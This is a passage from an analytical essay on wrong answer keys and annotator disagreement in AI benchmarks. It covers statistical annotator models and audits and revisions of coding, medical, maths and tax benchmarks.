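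The way the items were chosen may explain some of this reversal. The program that flagged the ImageNet pictures was a ResNet-50, and a picture entered this group only if the workers agreed with the program's suggestion. Models of the same family were therefore likely to do well on these pictures, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

### Estimating mistakes without a key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each annotator is wrong without knowing the right answers. Their example was several doctors recording the same patient's history. The model assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator's probability of giving each label depends only on that true label.

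In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories. Category 1 is the true label for 20% of items and category 2 for the other 80%. Three annotators label one item.

| Annotator | Says 1 when the truth is 1 | Says 1 when the truth is 2 | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| B | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2 |

The probability that an item belongs to category 1 and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that this item belongs to category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. A and B often label category 2 items as 1, and C seldom misses a real 1.

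One can estimate the annotators' error rates by first treating the majority votes as true and counting how often each annotator disagrees with them. Those rates give better estimates of the labels, which in turn give better estimates of the rates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The majority votes are then corrected using error rates that were first estimated from them, just as touch was corrected by thermoscopes that were first checked against it.

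This explains clearly how a majority vote can be wrong, but the model assumes that there is a true label and cannot be used to test whether there is one. It also assumes that, given the true label, the annotators make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality, though a very useful one. If the annotators share a mistake, the model will treat it as the true label. Passonneau and Carpenter saw this when annotators marked names in a text and several of them missed the same hard-to-spot names. They add that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

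### Keys that strong models miss

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys by analyzing how 114 language models answered about 21,000 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks. On an ordinary item, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, weaker models sometimes match it by guessing, while stronger models are more likely to choose another answer.

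Land and Bikel fitted the S-shaped curve of item response theory to each item twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. They flagged the 874 items that the second curve fitted better. To check these flags, they used another language model, GPT-5.4, to evaluate several strong models' arguments about each item. By that check, 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys were wrong, excluding items that were a matter of opinion. Of all the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

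One flagged key was wrong because it marked a guide to Japanese business etiquette as the better response, even though the guide claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Another item asked for the better of two solutions to a geometry problem, but no key could be right because both solutions gave the correct angle, 37°.

Land and Bikel also found one model that agreed with the suspicious keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They think it may have been trained on the benchmarks' labels, or on data shaped by them.

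The check is partly circular, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model, and "wrong" may come to mean "rejected by strong models". Removing GPT-5.4 from the group of 114 hardly changed how the items ranked by suspicion, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all the strong models share. Strong models can also converge on an attractive wrong answer while weak ones guess, and the responses then look the same as they would with a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as candidates for review, not as corrections.

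*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewing disputed keys before changing them matters a great deal. The paper audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flags 1,140 questions on which the majority of models disagreed with the key. An automated checker that searched for evidence examined 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%), rejected the flag in 653, and left about a tenth undecided. Replacing the keys with the models' majority answer would have made nearly three good keys wrong for every bad one it fixed.

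Berriche and colleagues checked only questions that the models disputed, so their 23.8% is not the share of wrong keys in these benchmarks. It also isn't directly comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%, which comes from the top of a ranked list and a different kind of check. But cybersecurity has public registers of known weaknesses, so a checker there can consult a source other than another model.

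### When the split stays

Some questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, have no official record to check answers against. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that for such questions "disagreement is not noise but signal". They asked online workers what relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. When the sentence called antibiotics the first line of treatment for typhus, everybody chose "treats". When another sentence described how people short of antibiotics during the Second World War used DDT against the insects that spread typhus, the workers split, mostly between "treats" and "prevents". Aroyo and Welty take the split as a measure of how vaguely the sentence expresses any relation. They found that the pattern of answers became stable with 15 to 20 workers per sentence.

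Benchmark builders often respond to annotator disagreement by writing longer instructions. Aroyo and Welty think this produces agreement without improving the labels. Under one set of guidelines, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

They conclude from such cases that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. That goes too far, since influenza has an RNA genome whatever people agree on. Their own practice is more moderate. They label a worker as low quality if he keeps disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agrees with any other worker. They also report that medical experts marked sentences as stating a causal link that the sentences didn't state, because the experts knew the link existed. This criticism assumes that some readings of a sentence are better than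 others.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested more carefully whether disagreement is noise. They showed about 500 pairs of sentences to 50 online raters each, who moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If the raters were making random errors around one right answer, their ratings should form a single cluster. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted the others with one bell curve and with a mixture of several. The mixtures usually predicted the held-back ratings at least as well, so the extra clusters were not accidents of the sample.

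For about 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a sizeable second cluster. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. For most pairs, the ratings gathered around one value, so the usual assumption of a single label was often sound. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 when people compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they read a paragraph first. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that a paragraph is also more tiring to read, which could increase the variance by itself.

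In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) attributes variation in labels to real disagreement, subjective judgement, and questions with more than one plausible answer. She argues that assuming a single truth affects how people collect data and how they train and evaluate models. This assumption seems to persist, as Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025 and call it a "positivistic fallacy" that leads builders into a "consensus trap".

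A strict operationalist can agree with these critics that there is no true answer beyond the votes. But he has no reason to prefer the full pattern of votes to the majority label, as they do, because he sees the two as separate procedures that define different things.

### Sixty, thirty, ten

Suppose a benchmark item consists of two sentences, "Anna tried to phone the school" and "Anna didn't get through to the school". A hundred annotators say whether the second follows from the first, conflicts with it, or does neither. Sixty choose "neither", 30 choose "follows" and 10 choose "conflicts".

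If the item has one right label, it is "neither", because people who try sometimes succeed, and the 40 annotators who chose another label made a mistake. Dawid and Skene's model would give "neither" a probability very close to 1. If each annotator gives the true label 70% of the time and each wrong label 15% of the time, and the three labels are equally common, then the votes favour "neither" over "follows" by (0.70 / 0.15)³⁰, or about 10²⁰ to one.

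The same assumptions also predict about 15 votes for "follows", give or take 3.6, but there were 30. The votes that make the model so certain are therefore also evidence that something is missing from it. This item may be harder than most, but that alone wouldn't explain why three times as many mistakes went one way as the other. The obvious explanation is that people usually say "tried to phone" when the call failed.

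On the other view, the key is the whole pattern of 60, 30 and 10, and a model does well if it spreads its own probabilities in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest measuring the match by cross-entropy,

−∑ *p* ln *q*,

where *p* is the share of annotators who chose a label, *q* is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over the labels. A lower figure is better. The table compares three models.

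| Model's probabilities for neither, follows, conflicts | Most likely answer, by the majority key | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | Right | 1.85 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Right | 0.90 |
| 45%, 50%, 5% | Wrong | 0.99 |

The majority key puts the first model above the third, and the cross-entropy puts the third well above the first.

Which ranking is better depends on what someone wants to know. A lawyer who asks what Anna's statement commits her to should call "neither" right and the 30 wrong. Someone writing Anna's message for her, who wants to know how readers will understand it, should care that nearly a third of them will think she failed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote an influential 2006 definition of the task, under which one sentence follows from another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Under that definition, the key is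 a claim about readers' inferences, and a sample of annotators can get that wrong.

Scoring against the distribution doesn't remove annotators' mistakes either. "Tried to phone" doesn't seem to conflict with "didn't get through", and the ten people who said it did may have overlooked the "n't". If so, a model that matches the 60, 30 and 10 split is reproducing their mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski evidently worried about this too, since they removed unreliable raters before checking whether the ratings formed more than one cluster.

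### Asking people to reread their reasons

One way to separate mistakes from real disagreement is to ask the annotators. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences, allowing more than one label per pair, and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it to that pair later rejected their own reason.

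According to the first sentence of one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. According to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said that the second sentence follows from the first, apparently having misread the cents as dollars, and rejected this a month later. Another said that the sentences conflict, because the text gives 5 or 6 cents and not $5. She too withdrew her reason, since the lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other annotators, half of the group, thought her reason made sense and would have kept her label, but it was an error under the study's rule.

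The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, and 129 of these, about 15%, were errors by this rule. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs still had an average of one and a half labels each, so much of the disagreement remained. An ordinary benchmark would probably show less, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a set whose earlier annotators had already disagreed.

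Their definition of an error is also operational, and it can be wrong. It misses a bad label when an annotator misreads the sentence the same way twice and stands by the label, and it may count a good label as an error when an annotator gives in to the other reasons and withdraws it.

*EVADE* (2025) studies whether language models can find annotation errors by writing reasons for labels and judging those reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to imitate how particular annotators explain their labels. One human judge compared the results on 50 pairs and found 45.5% of the trained model's explanations plausible for the annotator in question, against 27% for a model that had only received instructions. An ordinary training method reached 43.5%, only four explanations fewer out of 200. The annotators' explanations therefore seem to reflect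 habits that a model can partly learn, rather than pure chance. But a habit can also be a systematic error. An annotator who always overlooks "n't" is as predictable as one who always takes "tried to phone" to mean that the call failed.

### What could settle it

Collecting more votes wouldn't settle what the 30 votes for "follows" mean. If each annotator has a 30% chance of choosing "follows" by mistake, a thousand annotators will produce about 300 votes for it. Asking the same hundred people again after a few weeks would help more. If they were all equally likely to slip, only about 30% of those who said "follows" the first time would say it again. If the 30 instead read the item differently from the rest, most of them would repeat their answer, though some might only be remembering it.

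The 30 should then also differ from the rest on similar items, such as whether "she hoped to come" implies that she didn't. Their reasons would also be evidence. If a sentence before the pair says that the line was engaged, more people should vote "follows", but those who overlook "n't" would presumably still overlook it. In principle, tests like these can sort most of the hundred votes into misreadings and interpretations.

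If a question is factual, one can check the answer directly by looking at the virus or running the program, instead of relying on annotators. This evidence can show that even a unanimous vote is wrong, which the annotators' answers alone cannot do.

Now suppose the item is a joke about a regional accent and the label is "offensive". Thirty of the hundred annotators call it offensive, 60 don't and 10 aren't sure. A month later they all give the same answers and stand by their reasons. Most of the 30 come from the region. Everybody agrees about what the words mean and who minds them. Some philosophers would say there is still a fact about whether the joke is offensive, but no further labelling could reveal it. The builders have to decide whose reaction they want the label to record. If they choose people from the region, a key based on all hundred votes is wrong, because most of the 60 who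 didn't call the joke offensive come from somewhere else.

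## What does a corrected benchmark claim to have put right?

Benchmark builders who find wrong answer keys or unfair tests usually repair the benchmark and publish a new version. If they call the new version a correction, they imply that the old one got something wrong. A strict operationalist would say they have only replaced one quantity with another. Several teams have revised well-known benchmarks since 2024, and how they treated the faulty items and old scores is evidence of what they think they were doing.

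### Tests written for one solution

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a fault that someone reported and a developer fixed, and its hidden tests are the ones that came with the fix.

One task comes from pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's parts. Users wanted the diagrams to show the data types that a program's author had written in the code. The developer who added this feature put some of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. A model can write code that draws the right diagrams and still fail, because without that function the test file crashes on loading, before any test runs.

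A task from the mathematics project SymPy has a different fault. The developer fixed three problems at once and wrote tests for all three, but the task description covers only one. According to OpenAI, its models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Such mismatches are common because developers write these tests to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that people working on a project often settle details in long discussions that the description leaves out.

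OpenAI already knew about the problem in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people working independently on each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers corrected the benchmark by leaving out tasks they thought unfair, without rewriting any tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required particular details, such as the name `get_annotation`, in 18.8% they checked for things that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults. Three experts had approved each of these tasks two years earlier.

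### How high could a model score?

If nobody can fairly solve the 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. So progress may have slowed because models were running out of tasks they could fairly pass.

However, 83.6% is not a strict limit, because a model can pass a faulty test by guessing the required detail or remembering the original repair. The best model's score of 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, is therefore compatible with different success rates on the tasks without faulty tests. If it passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31 of them, which is how many nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved, it solved 89% of the others. If it passed all 82, it solved 77%.

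OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are longer and more realistic. In eight months the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

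If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 70% are sound, yet the best model had passed 80.3% of all the tasks, or 587. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count of 531 sound ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count of 482.

One explanation is that some tests barely check the feature that the description asks for, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Even 69 such tasks can't account for all 105 undeserved passes. The rest may be lucky guesses, remembered solutions, or sound tasks that the engineers wrongly called broken. OpenAI found some remembered solutions in SWE-Bench Pro, but many fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

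Some of the broken tests reject working code and others accept code that doesn't work, so we can't tell whether 80.3% is too high or too low just by knowing that 30% of tasks are broken.

### Changing questions and keys

Other revisers have had to work out the right answers. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that annotators labelled each question in a corrected subset, MMLU-Redux, with its type of error, if any, and confirmed the error from the question's original source where they could find it. The annotators also suggested right answers, but the researchers did not put these into the key. The researchers retested models on the subset and found that automatic methods had trouble repairing the rest of MMLU, even with the error labels.

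MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of a stroke, from a doctor's notes. Its builders had produced the answers by using GPT-4 to pick out the values and a program to combine them. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, the program counted one part of a coma score twice. A third question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's was low. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate every answer from the notes alone. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing the original or the recalculated answer.

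Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked specialists whether each question gave enough information for a definite answer and whether the answer key was right. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and other experts chose between the proposals.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. A May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before Epoch released new scores.

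The smallest of these repairs concerns RuleArena Tax, a benchmark on United States income tax. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports that the program that computed its answer key ignored one line of the tax form, which requires subtracting one amount from another and entering zero if the result is negative. For one taxpayer, 7,102 − 8,192 is −1,090, so the form requires a zero. Her other taxes and payments come to 703, so she owes $703, but the key gave her a refund of $387.

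| Benchmark | Who decided | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | Five runs of one model, by vote; physicians for 50 cases | At least 27% of 1,047 keys probably wrong, or no answer possible | The same answers score 16–23 points higher |
| HLE-Verified | Specialists, with help from models | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 left as uncertain | 8–12 points higher |
| FrontierMath v2 | AI-assisted review, then people | 135 corrected and 12 removed, of 350 | Higher for all models, rankings similar |
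| RuleArena Tax | Two researchers, from the tax form | 27 of 300 keys changed | The same answers score 5–8 points higher |

GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the Humanity's Last Exam text questions where the revisers had changed the question or the answer key. Its gain over all text questions was about a quarter as large, so the revisers must have changed the question or key for roughly a quarter of them. Many of their other revisions presumably affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score.

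For FrontierMath, the effect of the correction is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model's strongest version scored 50% on the three easier tiers before the correction. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers needed correcting or removing. If no model could have scored on any of those 128, GPT-5.4 had solved nearly nine in ten of the sound problems. But some of the errors may have left the answer key correct, so this is an upper estimate.

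### What the revisers assume

To call such changes corrections, the revisers have to assume that:

1. the task had an aim that its key, tests or wording failed to express;
2. somebody can judge whether an answer is right without relying on the old key;
3. the old and new versions measure the same ability;
4. the old scores were wrong, and not just scores on a different test.

Zhai and colleagues state the assumption about aims openly. They allowed only repairs that preserved the "original evaluation intent", and marked an item as impossible to repair if fixing it would change that intent. The intent is usually obvious. For example, one answer key gave a general geometry formula that failed in small cases, and whoever set the problem must have wanted a correct formula.

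Another of their examples is less clear. To write text faster, a company can have a small language model draft it and a larger one accept or reject each piece. The question asked what share of the draft the larger model should accept if, as a check, the same model does both jobs. The key said less than 1, because a graphics chip does slightly different calculations for the two jobs, so the rounding differs. The revisers changed this to exactly 1, as the method's formula gives, and said that the old answer confused theory with engineering. They are right about the formula, but the old solution explained its reasoning, so the question's author apparently wanted the answer they removed. The revisers decided this case by what they thought the question should mean, so their standard was not simply the author's intention.

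The revisers judged answers without the old key, using whatever evidence the subject offers. An engineer can look at pylint's diagrams, and anyone can read the tax form. Ye and colleagues say that a key is an estimate of the answer that "a conscientious physician would provide". These checks can also go wrong. Only one physician worked on each of the 50 cases, and Ye and colleagues note that physicians make arithmetic mistakes and disagree with one another. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed by 49 tasks.

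The assumption that both versions measure the same ability is the hardest to check. There is some evidence for it: Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings on the old and new FrontierMath, and the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' table of scores kept their order. But a revision can also change what a benchmark covers. If engineers drop coding tasks with vague descriptions, the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can work out what a vague request means, which is part of a software developer's job. Zhai and colleagues repaired only items in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because experts can settle disputes more reliably there. Most of the doubtful items in engineering and the humanities therefore stayed doubtful, and a test that leaves out the uncertain items will cover those subjects less.

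### What happens to the old scores

On the rival reading, a new version of a benchmark simply defines a new quantity. An operationalist who takes this view needs none of the four assumptions, and can point out that people who revise benchmarks number the versions and often keep the old ones. Epoch, for example, still has a page for the first FrontierMath, which it now labels "old".

But the changelog on that page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, describes two faulty problems that Epoch found in January 2026. For one, the program that checked the answers was faulty. Epoch ran the repaired program on answers that models had already given, and five of them turned out to be right. The other problem itself contained a mistake, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on that tier, and two solved it. Epoch then changed the published scores, which it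 would have had no reason to do if each old score had been a correct value of an old quantity.

Epoch also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but their answers were marked wrong because they didn't match the answer key. Epoch left those scores unchanged only because the public problems are for illustration.

The rival reading fits another of Epoch's changes better. In November 2025 it let models generate ten times as much text per problem, because a growing number were hitting the limit. It retested some recent strong models and kept the old scores for the rest. An old score is still a correct measure of what a model could do within the smaller limit.

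Xiao and Cai turn this difference into a rule. If models saw the same policy, question and case, and only the key or the scoring program was wrong, researchers can rescore the old answers. If the revisers add a missing rule to the question, models have to answer again, since they now have more information. Some revisions create a different task. In one set of questions about airline baggage, the rules allowed several ways of allocating a passenger's bags, and later researchers added the requirement to choose the cheapest. Xiao and Cai call this an amended task rather than a corrected label. They also ask anyone who removes items to report both totals, because the score then describes a different set of questions.

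Sometimes revisers can choose whether to change the tests or the prompt. In February OpenAI described the fault in the SymPy task as tests that were too wide. By July it was calling faults of this kind underspecified prompts. Both descriptions are fair, because the tests check for more than the prompt asks. OpenAI could remove the extra tests and rescore the old solutions, or it could add the two missing problems to the prompt, in which case the models would have to try again at a harder task.

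An operationalist is therefore right about amended tasks, and revisers agree with him. But he can't explain why they treat the other cases differently, since on his view every revision produces a new quantity.

The clearest example of the other kind is a set of 96 questions about tax law. One correct answer was $259,487, and a model answered $259,487.13. The scoring program deleted the decimal point, got 25,948,713, and marked the answer wrong. It also used a formula that rejected every whole number, including zero, when the right answer was zero. Xiao and Cai repaired both faults and rescored the same answers from three models. The scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

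A strict operationalist can again say that the first scores correctly reported how often the program accepted an answer, which mostly depended on whether the model had left out the cents. But the old program's formula accepts any answer within about 10% of the right one, so it can't have been meant to reject an answer that was 13 cents out. We can therefore tell from the procedure itself what it was meant to do, and that it didn't do it.

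He can still reply that all this is evidence only of how revisers talk and behave, and that they may be mistaken in thinking that one ability lies behind both versions. That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that "legal reasoning" or "mathematical ability" must be a single attribute. But the tax scores don't depend on such an attribute. The model got a definite number of the 96 amounts right, and the first scores gave the wrong number.

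### Checking mostly the failures

All four revisions in the table raised scores. This may be because benchmark faults mostly lower scores, or because auditors mostly checked items that models fail.

The programmer did this too. She read the 70 programs that had failed and none of the 130 that had passed, so she could only find mistakes that had lowered the model's score. Suppose she now reads 26 randomly chosen passing programs and finds two that don't do what the description asks. That suggests about ten such programs among the 130. The ten undeserved passes would cancel the ten undeserved failures, and her best estimate would be 65% again. The sample is small, so the real number could easily be three or 25, but she can't assume it is zero.

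Auditing only one model's failures can also favour that model. Suppose the tests for 20 tasks each require a detail that the task description doesn't mention, and two models write working code for all 20. Each model happens to include the required detail in ten tasks, independently of the other. If auditors repair the ten tasks that model A failed, A's score rises from 10 to 20. Model B failed only about five of those ten, so its score rises to about 15. B still loses marks on the five or so tasks that it failed and A passed, so A seems better although the models are equally good.

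OpenAI's two audits suggest that the choice of tasks to check affects which faults an audit finds. In February OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and lenient tests were not among the main types of fault it reported. In July it ran a filter over all of SWE-Bench Pro and found that lenient tests were common.

Xiao and Cai looked for errors in both directions. In one benchmark, set in a simulated company, an agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The scoring program checked only the cost, so a reply with the right total but the wrong verdict on the budget got full marks. In another benchmark, the scoring program left out questions that a model had not answered in a readable form. When Xiao and Cai counted these as failures, one model's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2% and another's from 52.3% to 47.9%.

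Some faults in a benchmark don't affect any score. A benchmark on tax law gives a program with each answer that is supposed to show how to reach it. In one case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but it still gets the correct total of $4,000, so someone who checked only the total would miss the mistake.

### Models as auditors

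Reading every task is slow, and people who revise benchmarks increasingly have models do it first. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computer set-up and asked them to look for contradictions. Auditing 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that specialists had already reviewed several times, they found 12 faults that the benchmark's builders then confirmed. One task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the scoring program searched the list for the name "Foscarnet".

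An auditor can find a fault like that without knowing the right list of drugs. The instruction and the scoring program can't both be right, just as two of Regnault's thermometers couldn't both be right when they gave different readings in the same bath. A model that compares documents carefully can find such contradictions even if it can't do the task.

On a second benchmark, where experts had independently found 24 faults, the five models together found 20 of them. Tu and colleagues don't know how many of the models' other flags were false alarms, and say that experts still have to judge each one.

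Letting models supply the new key is riskier. Gemini's recalculated answers for MedCalc-Bench counted only if at least four of its five runs agreed, or three with a fourth very close. But the runs are not independent, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and if Gemini misapplies a medical rule once, it may well do so every time. The physicians' 50 cases give some idea of how often this happens. The new answers matched theirs in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. If the physicians were right, the new key was much better than the old one on these cases, where the two disagreed most, but still wrong in about a quarter of them.

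An answer key that models helped to write may also favour models. When Humanity's Last Exam was revised, models proposed some of the corrections, although experts made the final choice. If an unsure expert accepted a plausible answer that several models had given, those models' scores on that question would rise whether or not the answer was correct. This could explain part of the large gains on revised questions. The revisers included the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, but the Qwen model in their table gained about as much as the others.

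People trusted early models partly because they did well on benchmarks, and now use later models to correct the benchmarks, much as thermoscopes came to correct touch. But a model can also learn from a benchmark's answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the old MedCalc-Bench answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, the first averaged 38% late in training and the second 52%, so the new answers taught the model something closer to what physicians do. If the new answers had contained a mistake that Gemini always makes, the second copy would have been rewarded for learning it. Gemini and the second copy would then have agreed with each other and with the answer key, and only someone who worked out the case from the patient's notes could have noticed the mistake.
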